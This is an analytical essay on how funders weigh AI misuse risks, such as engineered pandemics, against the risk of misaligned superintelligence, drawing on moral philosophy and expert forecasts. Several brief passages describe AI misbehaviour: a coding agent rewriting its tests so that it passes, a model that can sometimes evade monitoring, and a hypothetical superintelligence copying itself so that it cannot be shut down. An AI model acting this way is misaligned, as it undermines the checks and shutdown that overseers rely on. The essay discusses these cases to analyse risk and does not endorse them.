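# Dividing resources between the misuse of narrow AI and the risk of misaligned superintelligence

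## The two risks and what is being divided

Artificial intelligence could contribute to a very large disaster in two ways. People could use it to design a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Or an AI system far more capable than any person could pursue goals that nobody meant it to have and permanently take control from humanity. Governments, charities and AI companies work on both problems, but they draw largely on the same limited supply of money and trained people, so they often have to take resources from one to give more to the other.

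A foundation with $10 million left to give this year might have to choose between two proposals. A biosecurity group would spend the money on software and staff to screen orders for synthetic DNA against the sequences of dangerous pathogens, so that suppliers can refuse suspicious customers. A university group would spend it on alignment research, the study of how to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. Either project would use the whole sum.

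Real funders' spending doesn't divide neatly between the two risks. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced £100 million of British public money for a laboratory that will use AI to detect new biological threats early and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Eight months earlier, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* had put funding for the Alignment Project, a grant scheme for alignment research, at about £27 million, part of it from companies. The two sums don't show how the government ranks the risks, partly because the Alignment Project had a second round to come. The October package that paid for the laboratory also included £120 million for the AI Security Institute, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The institute, a state body,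 both runs the Alignment Project and tests chatbots for bioweapon misuse.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the AI developer OpenAI, addresses both risks in a single programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the programme covers engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models themselves and AI's effect on young people, and that more than $130 million of grants are close to final. Zaremba also writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. The Foundation now regards alignment as one part of what is needed, and has to decide how large a part.

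### The terms

Narrow AI here means AI that is dangerous in one or a few fields but could not take or hold power over humanity by itself. One example is a program that predicts how a genetic change will affect a virus's spread. Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, calls such software a "savant" in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. The term is broad enough to include even a pocket calculator, as well as a program that predicts how proteins fold.

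Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. None exists, but an example would be a single system that could out-research the best virologists, out-argue the best lawyers and out-plan the best generals. Sotos contrasts a savant with a superintelligence using two radar charts, each with 20 fields of ability around the rim and a circle marking human performance. The savant exceeds human performance in two fields and the superintelligence in 17.

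Most of the AI systems that now worry people are neither narrow tools nor superintelligences. They are general assistants that write code, draft letters and answer questions about microbiology, far better than most people at some of these tasks and oddly poor at the rest. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. "Narrow" is a matter of degree. A general assistant counts as narrow as long as its weaknesses would stop it from seizing and keeping power, and a later version may not count. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a company facing both risks in the same week. OpenAI was putting $1 billion into defending essential services against AI-driven attacks while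 launching Astra, then its most advanced model, which can sometimes evade human monitoring.

A misuse hazard is a way people could deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks the biological case into steps: a model has dangerous knowledge, somebody uses it to make and release a biological agent, and many people die. The AI may work exactly as its makers designed it to.

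Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. A small example is a coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and rewrites the tests so that it passes. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) separate misuse from misalignment by whether the main responsibility lies with the person using the tool or with the system itself, but they concede that many real cases mix the two. The 2026 call for biosecurity proposals from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, lists both bad actors with AI help and capable AI systems themselves as sources of danger.

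Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over humanity against its will. A misaligned superintelligence might, for example, copy itself to data centres in many countries and acquire enough money, factories and weapons that nobody could shut it down. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, and a takeover could happen either way. Most misalignment is far less serious, such as when an agent rewrites its tests and wastes an afternoon of somebody's time.

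### Recoverable and permanent

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A recoverable catastrophe is a disaster after which civilisation can regain its long-term prospects, however many people die.

Suppose an engineered pandemic kills three billion people, far more than any disaster in recorded history. About as many people would remain as were alive in 1990, and if enough farms, libraries and institutions survived, their descendants might in a century or two have everything the dead could have hoped for. Suppose instead that AI systems kill a few hundred people while taking over, keep everyone else fed and housed, and never again let people decide anything important. The takeover would kill far fewer people than the pandemic, but it would be an existential catastrophe because people would permanently lose control of their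 future.

Writers on AI risk define "catastrophic" and "existential" differently, so they often misunderstand one another. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and they class permanent disempowerment and an unremovable totalitarian regime as existential, along with extinction. Chin counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least several million people, and treats existential catastrophes as a subset. Sotos defines a collapse of civilisation as a profound loss of technological capacity, and counts any such collapse as an existential threat, whether or not later generations could rebuild. A plague that is existential by Sotos's definition may therefore be a recoverable catastrophe by another writer's.

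The cause of a catastrophe doesn't determine whether it is existential. A pandemic could have permanent effects, and people might reverse an apparent takeover. Each kind of catastrophe has its own permanence probability, *q*, which is the chance that it proves existential if it happens.

### What can be moved from one risk to the other

Cash is the easiest resource to move between the two risks. A foundation can switch an uncommitted grant from screening to alignment in one board meeting. But the up to £200 million that OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British biosecurity laboratory consists of computing power, model credits, model access and technical support rather than cash, as Stan points out. The laboratory can't use credits to pay virologists or buy freezers.

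Skilled people are slow to move between the two fields. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit running a programme to develop biosecurity proposals, cites a count of fewer than 200 people worldwide who work full-time on catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens. In a field that small, twenty departures would remove more than a tenth of the workforce. Those who left would be of little immediate use to alignment, because a virologist cannot quickly become a machine-learning researcher. Security specialists, grant-makers and policy staff need less retraining to move. Students who have not yet chosen a field can enter either, so the supply of people is much more flexible over ten years than over one.

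Computing hardware is nearly interchangeable between the two risks, since the same chips can model a protein or test a language model for deception. Access to particular models is less interchangeable, because developers decide who gets it and for what. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a scheme that offers the company's GPT-Rosalind model to vetted developers and US government partners for work on biodefence and public health. An alignment researcher who wants to study a model's inner workings needs separate permission.

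Political attention is scarce, and more money cannot always increase it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening system that the US executive branch has designed for federally funded science. Only Congress can close the gap for everyone else, and the text that would do so is already written. The measure still needs legislators' time, and a bill on advanced AI would compete for the same committee hours. However, political attention cannot be redirected at will. It shifts in response to frightening incidents, and one such incident might well raise interest in both risks at once.

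Governments can hardly transfer the strictness of rules on models from one risk to the other. Restricting a biology model to vetted users does nothing to align the model's goals, and relaxing that restriction frees no resources for alignment research. But developers and voters will tolerate only so much testing, delay and restricted access, so a government that imposes one kind of rule may find little tolerance left for another.

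### The next dollar

The foundation with $10 million may be tempted to ask which risk is bigger. What it needs to know is how much its own money would change. The marginal return is the expected harm that one more unit of resources prevents:

marginal return = loss if the event happens × fall in its probability per extra unit spent

This is *L* × (−Δ*p*/Δ*x*), where *L* is the loss, *p* is the probability and *x* is spending. The minus sign is there because *p* falls as *x* rises.

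Some invented numbers show why the larger risk need not get the money. Let a takeover cost 1,000 units of value and have a 10% chance of happening, and let an engineered pandemic cost 100 units and have a 5% chance. The expected loss is 100 units from takeover and 5 from the pandemic, so takeover is the larger risk by a factor of twenty. Now let $10 million of alignment research cut the chance of takeover by 0.001 of a percentage point, while $10 million of screening cuts the chance of the pandemic by 0.02 of a point. Then:

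alignment: 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01; screening: 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02

Screening prevents twice as much expected harm. This calculation doesn't use the 10% and 5% figures, which matter only indirectly. For instance, a risk that is already close to zero can't be reduced much further.

The result is also easy to overturn. Screening reduces the probability of a pandemic by twenty times as much as alignment research reduces the probability of a takeover, so alignment research is the better use of the money if a takeover is more than twenty times as bad as the pandemic. The example assumed it was ten times as bad. Someone who thinks a takeover is a thousand times as bad, because the loss is permanent, would conclude from the same estimates of what the money achieves that alignment research does fifty times as much good as screening.

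Some spending makes a disaster less severe instead of preventing it. Faster vaccines, for example, do not stop an attacker. The formula can still account for them if the event is defined by its size, such as "a pandemic that kills more than a hundred million people", because faster vaccines make that less likely. The answer also holds only for this $10 million. Once screening covers most DNA suppliers, spending another $10 million on it will probably reduce the risk by less.

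### Two simple positions

People who say "existential risk first" argue from the permanence of the loss. Grey and Segerie trace the reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work. Humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, so all the protection has to be in place beforehand. A permanent loss can therefore outrank a much likelier disaster from which the world would recover, and supporters who think a misaligned superintelligence is the likeliest cause of permanent loss give it top priority. Grey and Segerie report a mild version, in which preventing such scenarios takes priority alongside work on current harms. Chin points to a related recommendation by Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, who modelled the paths to a superintelligence catastrophe and concluded that studying it should be a significant research priority.

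"Present dangers first" starts from what people can already do. Sotos argues a strong version of this position, in which an intelligence of any level can hurt people only through something that acts on the world, such as a weapon, a laboratory or a computer network. Malicious people with savant software can already use these things. A superintelligence that set out to kill everyone with a plague would be repeating a plan that humans could have tried earlier. The biological software would have to come before the superintelligence, because a system that excels at everything must include it.

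Sotos then estimates how much danger a superintelligence would add. If *N* independent actors can each end civilisation, and each does so with probability *P* in any year, civilisation's median remaining lifetime in years is ln 0.5 / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)). If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence that is no more dangerous than one of them shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

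Sotos also considers a far deadlier machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year. That risk is equivalent to adding about 50,000 biologists, and in the scenario with 3,000 biologists it would cut civilisation's median survival time from 231 years to about 13. Sotos argues that 50,000 people with the power to end civilisation are a nearer and more likely prospect than software that wants everyone dead. On this view, money should go first to securing laboratories, weapons and networks and to containing savant software, and worry about superintelligence is "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

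## How much worse permanent loss is than recoverable disaster

The choice between DNA screening and alignment research depended on whether a takeover is more than twenty times as bad as the pandemic. Philosophers have given answers that imply ratios from under three to several million. They disagree mainly about what we owe to people who may live in the future and how many such people there will be.

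### Parfit's two wars

The philosopher Derek Parfit put the question in its best-known form near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that this order runs from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the step from peace to the 99% war is bigger than the step from the 99% war to extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater". In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert say the thought experiment has influenced billions of dollars of spending and thousands of careers.

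Parfit thought the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to disagree. A count of deaths supports their answer, because in a world of 8 billion the 99% war kills 7.92 billion and the war that kills everyone adds only 80 million. Parfit's reason was what would come afterwards. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion. Eighty million survivors could rebuild, and then nearly all of human history would still lie ahead. Parfit thought this should matter to utilitarians, who would count the lost happiness, and also to people who care more about science, art and moral progress, most of which may be still to come.

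Parfit was right about how most people make this comparison. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave about 2,300 British and American participants a version that replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the toll from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater. Of the 213 British adults who reached that question in the plain version, 50 chose the difference between 80% dying and extinction.

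Other participants saw different versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors' descendants would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was the greater one.

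| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and forget the future. The zebra and sterility results fit that explanation, although the American rise for sterility, from 19% to 29%, could be chance. The reminder is weaker evidence because it printed "the long-term consequences" in bold, and some participants may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. The last row is the most interesting for a funder. About a quarter of the British adults and a third of the Americans still thought the step from no catastrophe to a survivable one was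 greater, even when the survivors were guaranteed a wonderful future. Those people probably disagree with Parfit about values, because the experimenters had told them to assume facts that favour his view.

### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom put numbers to Parfit's judgement in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) by estimating how many people could live in the future. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He calls this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

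The argument next assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that it is a loss if a good life never happens. Bostrom then observes that an existential catastrophe forfeits nearly all of those lives, while a recoverable disaster forfeits very few. He multiplies the number of lives at stake by the reduction in risk. On this reckoning, reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, which is as good as saving a hundred million people for certain.

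The argument changes how a funder should value work against a pandemic. Let *D* be the immediate harm a catastrophe does, *F* the value of the future that a permanent loss would forfeit, and *q* the permanence probability. Then:

expected loss if the catastrophe happens = *D* + *qF*

For the pandemic that kills three billion people, *D* is 3 × 10⁹ lives, and Bostrom's *F* is 10¹⁶, so *qF* exceeds *D* once *q* is above about one in three million. Anyone who accepts all of Bostrom's premises should therefore give almost no weight to the three billion deaths when setting priorities, and consider only how likely the pandemic is to end or permanently cripple civilisation.

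Bostrom condensed this into a rule of thumb he named Maxipok, under which people acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A foundation that followed it would compare screening with alignment research only by how much existential risk each removes per dollar.

### People who may never exist

Many people reject the premise that it is a loss if a good life never happens. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. The philosopher Jan Narveson, who defended a version of this view in the 1970s, favoured making existing people happy but was neutral about creating new happy people.

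If that is right, *F* shrinks to whatever living people would lose. Extinction is still horrifying, but it is only about three times as bad as the pandemic. It kills 8 billion people where the pandemic killed three billion, and ends every project and tradition the dead cared about. A takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive might even be less bad than the pandemic. Suppose 8 billion people lose all say over their future, and this makes the rest of each person's life a tenth less valuable. That loss is comparable to 800 million deaths, roughly a quarter of the pandemic's toll.

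On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with a careless energy policy that leaves the people of 2250 poor and sick. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it changes who exists. The policy has not made the people of 2250 worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Parfit did most to expose this problem. Few people can accept the conclusion, and the revisions philosophers have proposed tend to restore some concern for future people. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person's coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

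### Duties to the living

A person can give future lives full weight and still think that the living come first, which limits how much we owe the future. Parents may put their own children before strangers, and a health ministry answers to the country's present citizens. Some philosophers add that a society owes amends to people it has wronged before it owes anything to the far future, or that individuals may keep some of their resources for their own lives.

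Views that give priority to living people are harder to defend when the numbers are extreme. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early asteroid-detection programmes had an expected cost of 14 cents per life saved, with nearly all of those lives in the future. Saving a life from malaria with bed nets costs about $5,000. By these figures, a donor who insists on bed nets in order to help living people pays about 35,000 times as much per life. Thorstad criticizes the estimate but concedes that an opponent who accepts such figures has a difficult task.

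Special duties also matter less when choosing between the two AI risks than when choosing between either of them and bed nets. If a takeover could happen within a few decades, its victims would include people now alive. Their safety alone could justify a great deal of spending, so a funder does not need Bostrom's premises to take extinction seriously. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. By that measure, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point is worth more than $3 trillion. However, officials devised the figure for much smaller hazards, such as dangerous roads, and it may not apply to a catastrophe this large.

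The public ranks preventing extinction below most present needs. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 251 Americans to rank eight social issues. Preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In other surveys, the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely this century to deserve the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. The threshold would be far below 1% by Bostrom's arithmetic.

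These rankings are hard to change. Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group, yet they gave extinction no more priority over health or education than the control group did. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in expected value didn't change people's priorities either. A sense of duty to the living might explain this, but the researchers did not measure it closely. They also didn't ask people to compare extinction with a recoverable catastrophe, so the surveys can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two AI risks. The results do suggest that a government that adopted Bostrom's weights would have very different priorities from its voters.

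### Discounting

Economists commonly discount future benefits by several per cent a year. One reason is that a benefit may never arrive. Another is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less merely because it comes later.

Pure time preference, even at a low rate, removes almost all of Bostrom's total. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, or 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. The discounted value of a steady population that lasts forever is only 100 times the value of one year at present. Many philosophers think such discounting is indefensible, because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason to care less about them than their place of birth.

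Discounting for uncertainty is much harder to reject, because nobody benefits from a century that humanity doesn't reach. The main modern objection to Bostrom's calculation is based on this point.

### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants that future lives count in full. But in *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to expect an enormous future, and therefore less to gain from protecting it.

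If humanity faces a constant 1% risk of extinction each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five. Its expected future is 1/0.01, or 100 years, however long the planet stays habitable. If a government halves only this year's risk, from 1% to 0.5%, it adds a 0.5% chance of 100 more years, or half a year in expectation. If the annual risk were 0.1%, halving it for one year would add a 0.05% chance of 1,000 more years, which is also half a year. The gain is the same because halving a larger risk removes more danger but saves a shorter expected future.

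Thorstad works in centuries. If each century of human life has value *v* and carries a risk *r* of extinction, the expected value of the future is:

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, close to several well-known estimates, the future is worth four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999. In either case, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv*, so even eliminating it gains no more than one century of human life, which is still a great deal. But a project that cut the risk by one part in a trillion would be worth less than one year of one person's life, and helping a few people out of poverty could easily do more good.

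Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one raises the value of reducing risk less than might be expected. If value grows in proportion to time, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century of present-day life. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2%, cutting it by a tenth is worth 50 and 49,950 centuries, respectively. The model can therefore produce astronomical values if risk is low, but mostly can't if risk is high.

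Thorstad uses the same reasoning against Bostrom's hundred million lives. Bostrom counts a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ as a 10⁻⁸ chance of humanity surviving the full billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance, the risk per century would have to average less than about two in a million over ten million centuries. That is about 100,000 times lower than the risk many longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) estimate for this century.

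The same correction applies to biosecurity. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut biological extinction risk by a relative 1%, and one of their models put its cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad finds that if the total extinction risk from all sources is 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for good global-health work. If the total risk is 1%, the original figures hardly change. Each of the two AI risks therefore reduces the value of preventing the other. If a takeover is likely and nobody can prevent it, averting a plague saves the plague's immediate victims but not much of the long future. Alignment likewise achieves less in a world that keeps having extinction-level plagues.

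The usual reply is that the danger will not last. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. If so, reducing risk now could again be hugely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the safety afterwards is nearly complete. The figures below, from *High risk, low reward*, give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. They are measured in centuries of present-day life and assume a risk of 20% a century until the danger passes.

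| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad finds the common reasons for expecting such a drop in risk inadequate. The appeal to growing wisdom is too vague, and he doubts that trends such as closer international cooperation could cut risk by the factor of hundreds or thousands needed. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more on safety, but the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas engineered plagues and rogue AI come from new technology. Colonies on other planets would protect people from asteroids but would be a poor defence against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

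Thorstad sets aside one reason for the hypothesis, that advanced AI might itself end the danger by managing the other risks, and explains in a footnote that it raises too many questions for a single paper. This is the most important version of the hypothesis for the choice between misuse and misalignment. If an aligned superintelligence could suppress engineered plagues and every later threat for good, then solving alignment would produce the long, safe future that Thorstad's pessimist does not expect, and the weight on permanent loss would rise again by several orders of magnitude. Civilisation would also have to reach that point intact, so the same belief makes it more valuable to prevent any earlier disaster that might be permanent. Whether AI could do this is unknown, but Thorstad's models show that a funder who gives permanent loss an enormous weight is relying on a forecast of lasting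 safety as well as on a moral view.

### Tiny chances and limited value

Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of securing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. The gamble saves ten million lives in expectation, ten times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly fail. Philosophers call a willingness to follow expected value this far "fanaticism", and many see it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

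One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but small probabilities can add up. The $10 million alignment grant lowered the chance of takeover by only one in 100,000. A thousand such grants might lower it by a percentage point, but no funder would make one if each dismissed its own share as negligible. The worry about fanaticism is strongest when the catastrophe itself is extremely improbable, and weaker when the catastrophe is fairly likely and only one donor's influence is small.

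Another remedy is to suppose that total value has an upper limit, and that each extra happy life adds less as the total grows. No prize would then be large enough to justify gambling on an arbitrarily small chance of winning it. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, find this intuitive up to a point. They imagine a hundred billion people living wonderful lives on an unspoilt Earth, and doubt that anyone should exchange this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

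But they find two problems with a ceiling on value. First, if the ceiling applies to the total value in the universe, the importance of saving humanity today depends on how many happy aliens there are, which seems irrelevant. Second, badness doesn't appear to level off, since ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad. People who adopt a ceiling to escape huge numbers may therefore not succeed, because a view that limits good but not evil could conclude that a minute risk of a vast, hellish future outweighs everything good that survival might bring, making extinction the better outcome.

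### Futures between the best and the worst

MacAskill and Assadi accept that the long-term future matters most and still reject Maxipok. They divide the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with subscript 0 for doing nothing useful and 1 for taking the action. Then:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀)

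The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe less likely. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

In their main example, which concerns misuse, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and the world's governments can remove a 1% extinction risk by forming a strong world government. Doing so would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future is worth 100 without the new government, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = +1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The plan leaves the world 4 units worse off, but it is still the better choice under Maxipok, which includes only the +1. If the extinction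 risk were above 5%, forming the world government would do more good than harm.

Maxipok would still be sound if every future were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, and no action could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. One defence of it is that value has a low ceiling. Another is that any decent civilisation would drift towards the best way of living. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to find out. A third defence is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that a merely pleasant future counts for almost nothing. They are agnostic about that, but point out that different groups could divide the galaxy between them. If half the stars went to people who used them well, the future would have about half its possible value.

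A defender of Maxipok can also argue that only catastrophe has effects lasting millions of years, because dictatorships and ideologies pass. MacAskill and Assadi think that advanced AI could change this. A system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check its goals against the originals indefinitely. They consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. They add that if only extinction does last, the rule should be to keep civilisation going in some form. Alignment would then no longer be the top priority, because AI systems that replaced humanity would continue the civilisation humans began. An engineered plague that killed everyone and left no machines behind would be worse, because it would end that civilisation.

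In online discussion of the argument, one commenter objected that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it cannot be false and should be judged by whether it leads people to better decisions than the alternatives they might realistically adopt. A single imagined case in which it fails doesn't settle that. The same commenter proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that harm the future would destroy more than 90% of its value and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Another pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but are unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent. A third thought that if thousands of groups divided up space, their differences would average out, so the main thing to secure would be survival until then. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short summary of the paper, complained that nobody knows how to reduce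 existential risk, since slowing AI down and racing to solve alignment are both supposed to do it.

The reply about heuristics has some force, since a charity needs a rule its staff can apply. But the world-government case matters for this budget, because strict surveillance and centralised control are among the obvious defences against misuse. Lasting damage short of catastrophe also affects the other side of the comparison, because a disaster that is recoverable by the usual definition can still do most of its harm in the far future. Suppose the pandemic kills three billion people, civilisation recovers, and the emergency governments never give up their powers, so that everything afterwards is 1% worse. On Bostrom's figures, that 1% is equivalent to 10¹⁴ lives, more than 30,000 times the death toll.

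### The range of weights

The views can be compared on two events, human extinction and the pandemic that kills 3 billion of 8 billion people. If the population recovers steadily over a century and the pandemic has no permanent effects, the loss is about 150 billion years of life. The ratios below assume this recovery and a constant population of 8 billion, except that the last row uses Bostrom's total.

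| View | Extinction is worse than the pandemic by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Only deaths count | 2.7 |
| All lives count, with 1% pure discounting a year | about 7 |
| All lives count, with a 20% extinction risk every century | about 20 |
| Value has a ceiling at 100 present-day centuries (an invented figure) | about 500 |
| All lives count, with a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards | about 34,000 |
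| All lives count, and humanity otherwise lasts a billion years | about 7 million |

The better use of the $10 million grant switched from screening to alignment research when permanent loss was twenty times as bad as recoverable disaster. Somebody who counts only deaths, or who discounts at 1%, should therefore fund the screening. Thorstad's pessimist is almost indifferent between the two, and everybody lower in the table should fund alignment research. These conclusions assume that an AI takeover would be as bad as extinction. If the machines kept people alive and comfortable, the person who counts only deaths would hardly mind, but the person in the last row would mind nearly as much as before, unless the machines' own civilisation had value.

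The highest factors also depend on the pandemic being entirely recoverable. If it has a probability *q* of causing permanent loss, its expected loss includes *qF*, and extinction can't be much more than 1/*q* times as bad, whatever moral view the funder holds. Bostrom's factor of seven million falls to just under a thousand if *q* is one in a thousand, and to about ten if *q* is one in ten, which is low enough to favor funding screening again.

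## How likely each risk is, and how likely it is to be permanent

The chance that a catastrophe happens and causes permanent loss is *p* × *q*, where *p* is the probability that it happens and *q* is the probability that the loss is permanent if it does. A funder who knows only that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore knows very little about the chance of permanent loss. In an invented example, an engineered pandemic has a 5% chance of happening and a 1% chance of causing permanent loss if it does, while a loss of control to AI has a 1% chance of happening and a 90% chance of causing permanent loss if it does. The pandemic is five times as likely to happen, but the loss of control is eighteen times as likely to cause permanent loss overall (0.9% against 0.05%). Forecasters have published many estimates of *p* but hardly any of *q*.

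### Forecasts for the next five years

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rate misuse and misalignment on the same scale. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, collected the first ratings in September 2025, and invited revisions in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

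The study covered 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on what they expected over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the four risks most relevant here.

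| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The "Weapons and cyberattacks" row covers misuse. "Dangerous capabilities" covers any AI ability that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident. It overlaps with the misuse and misalignment rows, so adding the three together would count some risks more than once.

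Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts thought such efforts would remove a little under half of the catastrophic risk from weapons and cyberattacks, and about the same share of the risk from misalignment. We can't conclude much from that similarity, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies, and they did not ask what any policy would cost. They also point out that a risk that starts high has more room to fall.

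The threshold for "catastrophic" is far too low for these estimates to tell us much about permanence. A million deaths is about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and Covid-19 killed several times as many. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage would cost roughly as much as Hurricane Katrina. But the top level of harm also includes threats to humanity's existence and authoritarian lock-in, and Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. One expert could therefore give catastrophic cyberattacks a 20% chance while thinking of a month of heavy losses for banks, and another could give catastrophic misalignment the same chance while thinking of extinction. The two risks look about equally likely on this scale, but their probabilities of being permanent might differ by a factor of a hundred.

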